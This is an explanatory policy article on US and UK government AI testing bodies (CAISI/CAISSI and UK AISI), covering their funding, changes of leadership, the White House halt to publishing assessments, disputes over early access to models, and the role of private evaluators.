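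The two comparisons are compatible. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million federal loan available over two years, which brings CAISI's funding for this year to about $15 million. UK AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, as Reporter.gr noted, or roughly $86 million at $1.30 to the pound.

The gap probably matters more for designing tests than for running them. A dozen successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's hardest cyber range would cost only about $2,000, but the range took five months to build. The institute will need a harder one now that models can solve it.

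Testing agents also takes more work than testing chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester would need to examine every step to find a huge mistake the agent might have made along the way.

Qualified testers are expensive. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that they could easily earn more in the private sector. If each tester cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

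CAISI's staff are nonetheless highly regarded. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning OpenAI's models. According to Transformer, the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The US government can also do more than the centre's budget suggests, because the NSA and other agencies have their own specialists and money. The gap with Britain would be smaller if these resources could be counted, though Britain's institute can also draw on the UK's cyber agency.

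A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year, still less than a quarter of UK AISI's. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. Transformer attributes the amendment's failure to a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million.

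### Three directors and a halt to publication

In April 2026, the White House asked Collin Burns to resign as CAISI's director four days after he started. It did so after realising he had been a researcher at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

A director who used to work for a developer may be too lenient with it or still have friends there. But some officials thought the real reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. If experience at a leading developer disqualifies people, CAISI also loses many of those who best understand how to test a frontier model.

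Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over later that month and left in July. A Commerce Department official indicated that his appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), so his departure isn't necessarily a sign of a dispute. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his main job. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

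The halt to publication is a more direct sign of political control. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models and sharing its work within the government.

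Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. A short pause could have been sensible while officials decided which details might help attackers, but the testing framework required by the order was ready by early August. White House officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement contained no test results, so the risk of helping attackers can't explain its removal.

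Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. This support is weak evidence about whether CAISI is strict, because a company may value competent testers and also prefer a civilian agency it knows to an intelligence agency that might slow its releases.

### Closer to the White House

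By mid-October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name is little evidence of how good the centre's tests are, but changes in whom its staff report to could affect what happens to the results.

On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays the report and the official explanation that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

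On 8 November, Associated Press cited two former government officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both articles may describe the same change, but Associated Press did not name the office. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

Some critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. This is more plausible after April and June, when the White House removed a director and stopped publication, but the Associated Press did not report that anyone had changed a test result. Political pressure could also hurt a company, since officials already in a dispute with a developer might welcome an alarming result about its model and ignore a reassuring one.

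Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June give this view some support. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. But Transformer judged that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. If the centre's staff had been involved in the discussions, they could have told officials early on whether weaker models could do the same things. Kratsios also told Congress that the centre could use more resources.

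The centre may gain influence while losing independence. Its findings would then have more effect on a release, but outsiders would be less able to check them. The fear of political control would be much weaker if the centre resumed publishing and some of its reports were inconvenient for the administration.

The informal arrangement also depends heavily on who holds which job. After the November elections, the administration replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. She could keep the arrangement or drop it without public notice. Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but officials could still order another halt unless the law also protected its right to publish.

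### How Britain lost and regained early access

Developers give UK AISI access to their models voluntarily, and have often done so because the institute is good at finding flaws and has built trust with their staff. In September 2026, it became clear that the institute also depends on the US government.

The dispute began when Anthropic did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI. Anthropic said the model was available only to certain American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It also said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad, the Greek news site Enikos reported. In June, the government had similarly let American organisations use Mythos 5 again before foreign ones.

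Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September. He said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interprets the request as covering the models released that week. If so, the institute could soon use the public versions like any other customer, but it would have missed the chance to warn the developers before launch.

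A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", explaining that the government wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received the models. UK AISI had tested Astra, but the official's claim could still be true if American agencies tested it first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, while the British government played down its likely effect.

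On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. Developers could again give Britain early access to their models without angering the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

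Narayan confirmed the restored access in a speech the next day. Asked how long it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so the reversal had a practical effect for at least one developer.

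The request had no known legal force, but the companies had seen in June what the government could do to a developer that resisted. In practice, UK AISI needs the developer to consent and the White House not to object. Britain could pass a law making early access a condition of selling a model there. A developer might then have to choose between breaking that law and defying Washington, or it could release the model later in Britain.

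### Whether one government's test can replace another's

Suppose that British testers would find 60% of the serious flaws in a new model and American testers would find 40%. If what one team finds has no bearing on what the other finds, together they would find 76%, which is 36 percentage points more than the American team would find alone. But if the Americans found only flaws that the British would also find, the two teams together would find only 60%, so the American test would add nothing to the British one.

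The limited public evidence suggests that the American test can't yet replace the British one. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. If developers had relied on CAISI alone, they might have missed those flaws.

However, a system card contains only what a developer chooses to publish. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, and some may be classified. Its staff have found serious flaws before, including in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. The two centres have also agreed to share research and work on testing, so CAISI may sometimes leave a line of attack to its British counterpart.

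A government can also use early access to fix weaknesses in its own systems. In his October speech, Narayan said two British government pilot projects had used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. An American test of the same model would not have found weaknesses in those systems. British hospitals and ministries need time to fix their flaws before attackers get a comparable model, so the American official's reason for going first applies to Britain too.

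If American agencies test a model for 30 days and British testers then need another two weeks, the developer has to wait 44 days or release the model before the British testers finish. If both countries tested the model at the same time, the developer could avoid this choice. A few foreign specialists would get early access to a model that can find flaws in American systems, but that would be a much smaller risk than the general release that follows.

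Much of what outsiders know about the hacking skills of American models comes from UK AISI. American tests can't replace that public information while CAISI isn't publishing. If UK AISI gets access late, customers in both countries could therefore have to rely on the developer's own account when the model comes out.

### What happens to a test result

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a release. A worrying result usually goes first to the developer, which can fix the flaw, restrict access, delay the model or do nothing. CAISI can also inform other American agencies, but Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to act on its advice.

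A tester that can't publish also can't correct a developer's summary of the test. In the summer, Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers thought Fable's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That account may be accurate, but with publication halted, CAISI could not issue its own report showing which tests it had run or what doubts it had.

The best-documented improvement is still the one to ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's staff found specific flaws in it, and OpenAI credited outside testing with making its products safer. GPT-5.6 is a less certain example, because Sam Altman did not say which of OpenAI's "many changes" to the model, if any, came from CAISI's tests during the preview. The preview can't have resulted from those tests, since the White House had asked for it beforehand.

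Anthropic launched Fable 5 while UK AISI was still working on a partial jailbreak. It withdrew the model only after the Commerce Department's order, which followed a finding by Amazon rather than by a government tester.

These cases show that government testers can help improve a product, but they don't show that a government finding changed a release date. The public record may also miss some of the testers' successes. If a developer fixes a flaw that testers found before launch and doesn't disclose it, outsiders can't see that the test made a difference. A developer may also prepare more carefully because it expects skilled testers, and that would not appear in any report.

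Developers could use system cards to make this influence easier to measure. For each serious flaw, they could publish when the testers reported it, whether the developer fixed it before release and whether the testers confirmed the fix. They could leave out how the attack worked, so an attacker would learn little.

The secrecy may also drive customers away. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of how it limits access to advanced models. They warned that customers who feared sudden restrictions from a "black-box" process might turn to Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Publishing test results would at least help customers judge whether a restriction was likely to last.

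The administration has since asked companies for more information. On 9 October, its new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. These reports could help government testers design better tests, but reporting an incident to officials doesn't make it public.

### Private evaluators

Private evaluators can sometimes see more of a company than either government centre does. For example, Anthropic has given METR the same access as an employee, which could let METR's researchers learn how managers responded to a bad result. But developers can limit that access or stop using an evaluator, as the Associated Press notes.

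| | CAISSI | UK AISI | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The US government | The British government | Varies; Anthropic pays Faculty, for example |
| What does early access depend on? | The developer's agreement | The developer's agreement and, in practice, the White House's tolerance | The developer's agreement |
| What limits publication? | The White House's halt since June 2026 | Confidentiality and security; it still publishes many results | The contract, including the developer's right to remove some information |
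| Can it block a release? | No | No | No |

Using both private evaluators and government testers protects against different kinds of pressure, because private evaluators don't need a White House official's permission to publish and government testers don't need to win another contract from the developer. Government testers are more likely than private evaluators to have classified knowledge of attackers, but they may never see the meeting where managers discuss the testers' findings.

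Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn told the Associated Press that the government's role becomes unclear if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. According to Transformer, a draft House bill called the Great American AI Act offers one answer by having CAISI license and oversee private auditors and requiring frontier developers to use one. Developers could still ignore their auditor's recommendations.
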